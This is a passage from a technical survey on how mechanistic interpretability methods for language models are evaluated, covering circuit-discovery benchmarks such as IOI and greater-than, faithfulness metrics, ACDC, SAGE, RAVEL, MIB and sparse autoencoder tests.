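They also used two compiled programs and a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied another task, in which Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The researchers who first examined that task wanted to learn where the recall happens, so they never claimed to have found a full circuit.

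The IOI circuit is the most studied of these. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained the behaviour with 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. For example, some heads suppress the name that occurs twice, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues believed this was the largest end-to-end attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model.

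Tracing a circuit like this takes a lot of skilled work. Researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it and similar prompts that don't, and decide how finely to divide the network. They then patch components or connections one at a time until they can remove no more, and often start again with slightly different prompts. Finally, they work out what each remaining part does. Conmy and colleagues automated only the patching. One of their IOI searches took eight minutes on a single graphics processor, though larger ones took hours.

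### Why success on these tasks may not carry over

Researchers choose tasks that suit their methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) states that it used IOI because the right answer is a single token, the prompt template varies in controlled ways, and the findings could be compared with existing work. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* picked greater-than because its circuit was already well understood. These are sensible reasons for any one study, but they keep research on the same few tasks.

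Activation patching works best with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, which templates can supply. The usual scores also require a right answer and a wrong answer that are each a single token. There are no such pairs or answers when a model writes a legal argument or decides over several paragraphs whether to mislead a user. A method could do well on all three tasks in the table without showing whether it works on such behaviour.

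The tasks also favour attention heads. Wang and colleagues reasoned that IOI only requires moving information between tokens, so they searched for heads and left MLPs out of their list of components. The docstring network has no MLPs. Greater-than is the exception. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that GPT-2 Small's last MLPs raise the probability of later years.

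Describing a circuit without the MLPs can hide how much its attention heads depend on them. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 heads of the IOI circuit stayed in place, but the heads that copy the right name began to lower the model's preference for it, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. So a list of heads that correctly describes the circuit in the intact model doesn't determine what those heads do. When Faumi repeated the study on the greater-than task, the type of component that mattered most differed between the two circuits, so a result on one standard task may not hold for another.

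Some circuits found for less tidy tasks match the full model poorly. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences that are ambiguous until a later word settles the reading. A circuit scores 1 if it alone separates the possible continuations as strongly as the full model does. One circuit in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, and two in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. The low Gemma scores suggest that the full mechanism involves many more features than the circuits included. An evaluator looking for a reference circuit would probably choose IOI over this task, which is how evaluations come to favor tidy circuits.

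Even small changes to the IOI prompt can affect an automatic method's results. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that edge attribution patching found on prompts with two people scored 0.07 on such prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. A circuit the same method found on prompts with filler text scored 0.33 on the plain two-person version, better than the circuit found on that version. These circuits were poor to begin with, so the result is stronger evidence about the fragility of this one method than about GPT-2.

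A famous circuit has another drawback when the method under test is itself a language model, because the model may "rediscover" the circuit by recalling published work from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit and names individual heads as the ones published for GPT-2 Small. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

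### When the method and the standard disagree

Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as a classification problem. Every connection in the network either belongs to the reference circuit or doesn't. As a method keeps more or fewer connections, the evaluator records two rates:

True-positive rate = reference connections the method keeps / all reference connections

False-positive rate = other connections the method keeps / all other connections

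A method's score is the area under the curve (AUC) of its true-positive rate plotted against its false-positive rate. As on InterpBench, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A high score can overstate a method's accuracy because so few connections belong to the circuit. For IOI, a false-positive rate of 3% means about 960 wrong connections, nearly as many as the 1,041 in the reference circuit.

They compared ACDC and subnetwork probing with a third method, HISP, which ranks components by gradients. Each method tried to preserve either the model's whole distribution of predictions or just the task's own measure, such as the gap between the scores of the two names:

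| Task | What the method preserves | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | All predictions | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Docstring | Task measure | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Greater-than | All predictions | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Greater-than | Task measure | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| IOI | All predictions | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| IOI | Task measure | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

ACDC is the best method on all three tasks in one version of the test and the worst on two of them in the other. Conmy and colleagues prefer the first version because a method can increase the task measure too much, leaving a circuit that does the task more strongly than the model does. That is a good argument for how to use ACDC, but the comparison still depends on which version is used, and the reference circuits give no basis for choosing between them.

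In a separate run on greater-than, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of them in the hand-traced circuit. On IOI, ACDC found nine heads at a strict setting, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. At a looser setting, it also found heads that work against the right answer, which Wang and colleagues had described, and several heads they hadn't. This disagreement is harder to interpret, because the extra heads could be errors by ACDC or heads that Wang and colleagues missed.

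The docstring task has examples of both kinds of error. ACDC left out two heads from the original account that turned out to play no part on docstring prompts, and it included a head that the original researchers later added themselves. It also missed a head that plays a supporting role, and found it only at a looser setting. A score that counts all of these differences as ACDC's mistakes would be wrong about the first three heads.

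When Conmy and colleagues ran the 37-connection docstring circuit alone, the right answer scored 1.6 points lower on average than the wrong ones. In the full model, it scored 0.48 points higher. A method could therefore match this reference circuit perfectly and still return a circuit that doesn't do the task. The original researchers had proposed those connections without testing them, because they lacked the software to do so.

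Evaluators also decide part of the standard themselves. Wang and colleagues drew connections between groups of heads, and Conmy and colleagues converted these into connections between individual heads by linking every head in one group to every head in the next. For greater-than, Conmy and colleagues left out many of the connections that the original account implies, because these would have made up more than half of the circuit. They acknowledge that their "ground truth" is not fully reliable and that this limits what can be concluded from the scores.

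### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers can also judge a circuit without comparing it to another one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines the three usual criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every component that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit is as small as it can be while remaining faithful.

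Completeness and minimality can conflict. If two heads each copy the right name and either alone is enough, a circuit with only one of them is faithful and minimal but incomplete. Adding the other head makes the circuit complete but no longer minimal.

Completeness is the closest of the three to what people mean by finding the true mechanism, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls it computationally intractable. Minimality is also harder to check than it looks, because removing components one at a time isn't enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can stop working when any single component is removed, yet still work when several are removed together. For example, if one component adds 2 to the output and another subtracts 2, removing either one changes the answer, but removing both does not.

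That leaves faithfulness as the usual score. For IOI, Wang and colleagues calculated

Faithfulness = 100% × (average gap between right and wrong name, circuit only) / (average gap, full model)

and obtained 87%. To run "the circuit only", an evaluator has to replace everything outside it with something, a step known as ablation. Miller and colleagues list six choices involved, such as whether to replace whole components or single connections, whether to do so at every token position, and what to put in their place. The replacement could be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on another prompt. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

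They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Scores were lower when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and when they made replacements at every token position instead of specific ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, so the components outside the circuit must have been reducing the full model's advantage for the right name under those settings.

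The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. In the IOI data, a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

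The sports task shows how much the choice of replacement can affect accuracy. When the researchers replaced every component with its average, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be if it guessed among the three sports. When they instead used activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, accuracy fell to zero, because those activations supplied a wrong answer.

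#### A correct circuit can depend on the test

Miller and colleagues found the same difficulty in the compiled network that calculates the fraction of x's, where every weight is known, so imperfections in hand-traced circuits may not fully explain these results. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. The connection counts as part of the circuit if the test replaces its activation with zero, which destroys the positions, but not if the test uses the activation from another input, which changes nothing.

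Conmy and colleagues counted some connections as correct that can't be detected by replacing activations with those from other inputs. Their methods searched with that kind of replacement and did poorly on the compiled networks. Miller and colleagues dropped those connections from the answer key and had all three methods search by connection. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly, so the poor scores had come from a mismatch between the search and the answer key. Even when every weight is known, the evaluator must decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task before choosing which connections belong in the answer key.

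Even under one fixed test, the more faithful of two circuits may not be the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. In some comparisons, the more faithful circuit behaved worse on prompts held back from the search, and changing the replacement changed which circuits looked better. Overlap with a reference circuit can't substitute for faithfulness, since moderate overlap didn't predict faithfulness in earlier work cited by *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

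### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of a circuit single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this with different algorithms that give the same answers, such as checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A".

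They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network alone, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. There were 536 on average, or about 45,500 altogether.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. Patching these neurons had to have the same effect as changing the results in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

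These counts somewhat exaggerate the variety, because two circuits that differ by one connection count as separate explanations. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. But the two algorithms really are different, and both passed a strict causal test on the same network.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so its size would suggest more explanations and its range of tasks fewer. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might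 disappear in language models but argue that someone would have to show why.

If a model can have more than one faithful circuit for the same task, scores based on overlap with a published circuit will be hard to interpret. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of this problem for language models, in which two faithful circuits share few of their connections. Suppose two such circuits have 100 connections each and share ten. If the first is the published circuit, a method that finds the second will have a true-positive rate of 10%, although its circuit works just as well.

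### When an imperfect standard can still rank methods

Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Evaluators could make a similar argument. They mostly want to know which of two methods is better, and a known circuit that is partly wrong can still show this if its errors don't favour either method.

Suppose a share s of the connections in the reference circuit are there by mistake. A method finds a share h of the correct ones and also selects a share g of the mistaken ones. Its measured true-positive rate is then

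(1 − s) × h + s × g

Let s be 20%, and let method A be better than method B at finding the correct connections:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct connections found (h) | 90% | 80% |
| Measured rate if both select 10% of the mistaken ones | 74% | 66% |
| Measured rate if B selects 60% of them | 74% | 76% |

In the first case, the mistakes lower both scores and narrow the gap, but A still scores higher. In the second, B scores higher because it makes the same mistakes as the people who traced the circuit. This could easily happen, because Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to follow the steps that researchers take by hand, including patching activations in much the same way. A method that works differently would be less likely to repeat the researchers' errors, and would score lower as a result.

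Connections that the researchers overlooked cause a different bias, because a better method will find more of them and each will count as an error. The size of the penalty depends on the metric. If a method finds 100 real connections missing from the IOI reference, its false-positive rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points, which hardly affects the AUC. But those 100 would lower the method's precision, the share of its 400 chosen connections that are in the reference, from 100% to 75%.

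A flawed reference is therefore good enough to rank methods when the differences between the methods are large compared with the reference's errors, when no method shares the habits of the reference's makers more than the others do, and when the search and the reference replace activations in the same way. Evaluators can't check the second condition directly, but they can check whether the ranking stays the same when they change the task, measure or type of replacement. The ranking by Conmy and colleagues changed when the measure changed. But ACDC came first again on InterpBench, where the circuits were built into the models rather than discovered, and this gives some support to the version of the test that Conmy and colleagues preferred.

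A negative control doesn't require a known circuit. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of the small network that continues repeated sequences and ran the same searches on it. Any convincing circuit a search finds in the scrambled network isn't real. HISP and subnetwork probing found such circuits to some extent, most clearly when they replaced activations with zeros. This counts against both methods whatever the true circuit in the trained network is.

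### Training networks whose circuits are small enough to check

Many of these difficulties arise because a circuit in an ordinary network is too large and tangled for anyone to check by hand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes a way to train networks with much smaller circuits. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

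The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. For each task, an automatic procedure removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping its error below a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task dropped sharply.

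One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

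Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. If this account is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one, because two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one open bracket among ten tokens. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a new failure meets the last and most demanding of the six claims that Shi and colleagues distinguish, and checking it requires no reference circuit.

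But small circuits can still be wrong. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the models compute. The choice of replacement matters here too, since the post reports that zeros usually give much smaller circuits than averages. Gao and colleagues used averages and accept that this is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They also interpreted only three circuits closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

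The main drawback is that these models are artificial, and nobody would train one except to study it. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers have not managed to scale them past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. Sparse weights also make the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons, so a method designed to undo superposition would face an easier problem here than in GPT-2. The tasks are again short, with two possible answers, so the selection problem remains.

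Removing weights from an ordinary model after training doesn't seem to be a substitute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tried this on image models and found that their circuits became slightly larger when matched for how accurately they reproduced the model.

Gao and colleagues instead tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Because training had rewarded the two models for working with each other's activations, the results show that the translation works for these signals, but not that the ordinary model uses the same circuit.

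## Replacing hand-made circuit knowledge with automatic methods

If a program could trace circuits, evaluators could test SAEs on many more tasks and models. Venhoff and colleagues built their evaluation method, SAGE, on this idea.

SAGE builds on a test that had circulated since 2024 and relied on the published IOI circuit. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compared SAEs with supervised feature dictionaries, which are sets of feature directions that researchers compute from labelled properties of a task's prompts and treat as approximate ground truth. They knew where in GPT-2 Small to compute these directions because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit. SAGE finds these locations with an automatic search instead.

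### Finding the locations by attribution patching

The user describes the task as a list of attributes. For IOI, these are the name that should complete the sentence, the name that occurs twice, and the order in which the two names first appear. The program then takes 250 prompts and pairs each with a partner that differs in one attribute. For example, it might pair "Then, Anna and Tom went to the store. Tom gave an apple to" with the same text with "Maria" in place of "Anna". If patching a connection with its activation from the partner changes the probability the model gives "Anna" relative to "Tom", the connection probably carries information about the missing name.

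Patching every connection separately would be slow, since GPT-2 Small has about 33,000 of them. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once:

L(patched) − L(original) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

L is the difference between the scores of the two names. A connection's activation is e on the original prompt and e′ on the partner prompt. One backward pass gives the gradient ∂L/∂e for every connection, so the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many connections there are.

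The formula assumes that L changes at a constant rate from e to e′, so its estimate can be badly wrong when the rate varies. Suppose L = ReLU(e), with e = −3 and e′ = 1. Patching raises L from 0 to 1, but the gradient at −3 is zero, so the formula gives an effect of zero. Venhoff and colleagues therefore average the gradients from the original prompt and its partner, which here gives 4 × ½ = 2. This estimate is still wrong, but the connection would no longer be missed in the search.

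They average each connection's estimate over the 250 pairs and keep the strongest 300 connections in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 70M, and the strongest 1,600 in Gemma 2 2B. They then separate the connections that raise L when patched from those that lower it. This gives cross-sections, which are groups of circuit locations that a given piece of task information passes through. Because the estimates are rough, they check the groups directly by replacing larger and larger subsets of each group with average activations. They keep the subset that changes L most and discard any group whose effect is less than 60% of the average across groups.

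### Comparing SAEs with a supervised dictionary

At each location, a least-squares fit on 10,000 prompts produces one direction u for every value of every attribute. Ten names for each of the two name attributes and two possible orders give 22 directions. The supervised dictionary then rebuilds an activation from the labels of the prompt:

h ≈ average activation + λ₁u(answer is Anna) + λ₂u(repeated name is Tom) + λ₃u(order)

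Venhoff and colleagues added the weights λ, choosing them to fit each activation as closely as possible. Makelov and colleagues had used the directions without weights, which suits names because a name is either present or absent.

An SAE has to rebuild the same activations, which are mostly the outputs of single attention heads. Makelov and colleagues had trained a separate SAE for each relevant part of each head, which would be expensive in a large model. Public SAEs often work on the residual stream instead. This is the running total that passes between layers, to which every attention head and MLP adds its output. Venhoff and colleagues adapt such an SAE to a single head in three steps:

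1. Run the SAE on the residual stream and list the latents that are active.
2. Take the dot product of each active latent's direction with the head's output, and keep the latents whose result is at least average.
3. Find the combination of those directions that comes closest to the head's output.

They reason that if a head writes an important direction into the residual stream, a good SAE must reproduce that direction. This doesn't always follow. If one head adds 2w and another adds −2w, the total contains no w, so an accurate SAE need not activate a latent for it. The SAE could then fail the test because it missed a direction that its input didn't contain. The third step can also make an SAE look better than it is. It gives every latent a new strength, so an SAE whose own activations are systematically too small would not score lower for that error.

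Two tests from Makelov and colleagues then compare the dictionaries. The first measures how much of the model's performance survives when reconstructions replace the real activations:

Sufficiency = |L(reconstructions) − L(averages)| / |L(original) − L(averages)|

If the gap between the names is 4 in the normal model, 1 with average activations and 3.85 with reconstructions, sufficiency is |3.85 − 1| / |4 − 1| = 0.95. A matching necessity score measures how much performance the model loses when the researchers remove the reconstructed part and keep the rest. The absolute values in the sufficiency formula are a weakness, because a reconstruction that reversed the model's preference, to a gap of −2, would score |−2 − 1| / |4 − 1| = 1.

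The second test measures how well the dictionary can be used to edit one attribute, such as changing "Anna" to "Maria" at every relevant location. With the supervised dictionary, this means subtracting one direction and adding another. With an SAE, the program tries every swap of one active latent for another, makes the swap that brings the activation closest to its target, and repeats this up to 16 times. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the answer it would give with the real target activations.

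### What the experiments found

Venhoff and colleagues ran the IOI task only on GPT-2 Small. The supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on sufficiency and necessity, and over 90% of its edits succeeded. Two public SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did worse on both tests, though the larger one did better than the smaller. Even 16 swaps hardly affected the model's predictions when the researchers tried to edit the repeated name or the order of the names.

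Makelov and colleagues had also found that SAEs controlled the model's answers less well than the supervised dictionary did, but one kind of edit failed differently in SAGE. When Venhoff and colleagues edited the repeated name at some locations, the model often predicted a general word such as "the". Makelov and colleagues had mostly edited this name in heads that suppress it. SAGE had selected the locations where patching increased the gap most, and Venhoff and colleagues think editing there weakened the suppression instead of redirecting it to another name. An automatic search for large effects can therefore choose different locations than a person who understands the circuit would, and a test at those locations can measure something different.

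The other task was induction, in which the model continues a repeated sequence with the token that followed last time. Venhoff and colleagues tested it on all three models, with names as the tokens to predict. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on sufficiency and necessity, and more than 80% of their edits succeeded. The SAEs again did worse, and in Gemma 2 2B, 16 swaps produced the right answer in 40–50% of cases. With two swaps, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with about 5% for one with 16,000.

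Some of this shortfall may come from the editing procedure. Finding the best set of swaps is computationally intractable, so the program picks the best single swap at each step, ranking swaps by distance rather than by their effect on the answer. The supervised dictionary needs no search and uses the correct labels for every test prompt, while an SAE uses only the activations. Comparing two SAEs is fairer because both have the same disadvantages, and the larger SAE does better on most measures.

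### How much prior knowledge remains

SAGE finds the locations automatically and without prior knowledge, but people still choose the attributes, their possible values, the prompt templates and the measure of success. Venhoff and colleagues' description of SAGE as fully automated and independent of prior knowledge is therefore true only of the locations. Researchers already knew which attributes worked for IOI, but for a task that nobody has studied, choosing them is part of the interpretability problem. The obvious choice can be wrong, as black and white discs were for the Othello network.

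Earlier knowledge also influenced the search. Venhoff and colleagues considered only connections between attention heads, and only at or after the last token that reveals an attribute. The restriction to attention heads suits IOI and induction, whose known circuits consist mainly of them, but it could miss an important part of the circuit for greater-than.

The test prompts were similar to the ones used to build the supervised dictionary. Ten names, two orders and two training templates allow only 360 different IOI prompts, so the 10,000 in the training set must include many repeats. The test template uses the same names but replaces the store with a café. A score of 0.95 therefore shows that the dictionary works on a slightly different sentence, but new names and differently worded requests were not tested.

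Two tasks are also too few to show that the method works in general, especially when the answer in both is a copy of an earlier token. For induction, the researchers searched for sequences on which the model already had a low error. They present Gemma 2 2B as evidence that SAGE scales to state-of-the-art models, but it was a small model even in 2024, and they tested it only on induction.

The validation is also partly circular. The search selects locations because changing them affects the gap between two answers, and the tests then score dictionaries at those locations by their effect on the same gap. High scores show that the labelled attributes account for most of what those locations contribute, but not that the search found the right locations. If attribution patching missed a second route to the answer, sufficiency and necessity could both still be above 0.95, because both scores count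 only what happens at the selected locations. Venhoff and colleagues could have checked the search independently on IOI by comparing its results with the 26 published heads, but they compared only the final scores.

SAGE therefore makes an approximate standard easier to produce once somebody has described the task correctly, but the standard may still be wrong. Venhoff and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that attribution patching limits the approach.

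### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

An evaluation can also avoid needing a known circuit by defining success entirely by how an intervention affects the model's answers. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for facts about five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The largest group has 3,552 cities, with attributes such as country, continent and language.

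Suppose a method claims to have found the feature for a city's continent. The evaluator runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but replaces the value of that feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". The evaluator then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The scores are

Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the new entity's

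Iso = share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays correct

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B. In the table, the scores for new entities come from entities that a method hadn't seen in training, and those for new prompts come from unseen prompt templates:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
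| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS searches for directions that produce the desired answer when the evaluator patches them. Huang and colleagues introduced a multi-task version that also trains the directions to leave other attributes unchanged. Methods trained on the results of interventions did best, and those that built their features without labels did worst.

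The benchmark mostly uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so a feature with no effect would score 0 on Cause and 100% on Iso, for a total of 50%. The SAE's score is slightly below that. One likely reason is that the SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so passing them through it can change an answer even when the evaluator alters no relevant latent. Huang and colleagues note this handicap, which the other methods don't have.

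The SAE results also depend on the classifier that selected the latents for each attribute, and on an SAE with only 16,384 latents, trained on 100,000 sentences for each type of entity. Any of these could cause a low score. Multi-task DAS trains directly on the two effects that the benchmark measures, although on different entities or prompts. Its higher score shows that Llama 2 has directions that can control these attributes fairly separately, but not that the model itself divides information about cities along those directions.

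Nobody knows the highest score that a perfect method could reach. A model might work out a city's continent from its country, so that changing the country would necessarily change the continent. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, as were latitude and longitude. They suggest that such pairs may really be entangled in the model. This is plausible because several methods failed on the same pairs, but all of them were applied only to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The model could keep the attributes separate elsewhere.

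### Comparing methods across tasks and models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark meant to show whether such rankings hold more widely. It tests methods on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 Small, for example, answers only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions correctly, so it is useful only for IOI.

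One half of the benchmark compares circuit discovery methods. It fixes the partner of each prompt, which removes one of the choices that made earlier faithfulness scores hard to compare. For a circuit C, faithfulness is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the difference between the scores of the original prompt's answer and its partner's answer, and "nothing" means that every component has its activation from the partner. A circuit with f = 1 separates the answers exactly as well as the full model, and a circuit with f = 1.3 separates them more strongly. Mueller and colleagues think that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes, so they replace it with two scores:

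- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows from a tiny share of the connections to all of them. It rewards a method for finding whatever helps the task, so f = 1.3 is better than f = 1.
- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1. It rewards a method for matching the model, so f = 1.3 is as bad as f = 0.7, and a perfect score is 0.

This settles part of the disagreement over ACDC, which ranked differently depending on whether it had to preserve the model's predictions or raise a task measure. Evaluators can now choose the score that fits their purpose.

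The benchmark also includes a network with a known IOI circuit, trained in the same way as those in InterpBench. On that network, Mueller and colleagues score each method by its AUC:

| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 (CMD) | IOI, Qwen (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
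| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across tasks, models and both scores. Methods that select whole components instead of connections did poorly, partly because selecting a component adds all its outgoing connections to the circuit.

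Surprisingly, exact patching often did worse than methods that only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues note that they had to use fewer examples for exact patching, and that the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. The second point can't explain the difference, because attribution patching also estimates each connection's effect separately. The smaller sample is a more likely explanation, but nobody has tested it.

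The methods rank in a different order on the known circuit than on the language models. With attribution patching, average activations worked slightly better than activations from the partner prompt on the known circuit, but far worse on GPT-2. CMD itself uses activations from the partner prompt, so it favours searches that do the same, and its rankings partly reflect how closely each search resembles the test. Mueller and colleagues expected this bias, and Miller and colleagues had already found it in compiled networks.

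CMD also barely reflects how a method performs on small circuits, because the area gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. A method whose circuits are useless up to 2% of the connections and perfect from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as most of the leading scores on GPT-2. But the hand-traced IOI circuit contains only about 3% of the connections, so this method could fail at the size researchers care about.

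### Testing a hypothesis about the algorithm

The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. Mueller and colleagues write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, and the method proposes which features hold one of the algorithm's variables. In two-digit addition, the variable might be whether to carry a one. The evaluator runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the values of the proposed features with those from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the features hold the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of these interventions on which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

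Here are the scores for three variables, averaged over layers:

| Method | Position of the right answer (ARC, Gemma) | Carry (Llama) | Continent of a city (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 | 54 | 75 |
| Mask over neurons | 63 | 47 | 66 |
| Mask over SAE latents | 54 | 38 | 64 |
| Whole activation | 43 | 35 | 48 |

DAS was usually the best method, as it was in RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues took their data on cities from RAVEL. SAE latents were no better than plain neurons, even though a supervised procedure selected the most useful of each. The SAEs came from large public collections, so the small size of the SAE in the original RAVEL experiment can't be the only reason SAEs did poorly there.

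Every entry in the table tests a method and a hypothesis together. No method did well on the carry variable, and Gemma's results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues say these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that directions can't capture. The scores don't distinguish these explanations from a failure of the methods. The same doubt applies to the SAE results, since a latent could match a unit that the model uses and still not help isolate a variable that a person chose.

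A high score is better evidence, because a wrong algorithm would rarely predict the results of so many interventions. But other algorithms could predict them too, as Méloux and colleagues found in their small networks. The benchmark also still relies partly on hand-made circuits. For the IOI variables, Mueller and colleagues searched only in GPT-2 Small, within four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, and left the other three models to future work.

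The measures themselves need testing, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using two of the scores in SAEBench, a popular collection of SAE tests.

### Human labels and edited images

Researchers who study vision models can use large sets of images that people have labelled in detail. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes to grade SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Their method requires no knowledge of a circuit.

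For each label, the method searches for up to three latents that together fire on the images it applies to, and scores the match with F1. It allows several latents because an SAE may split a concept such as "striped belly" between a latent for stripes and others for particular kinds of belly. This gave better matches than requiring a single latent.

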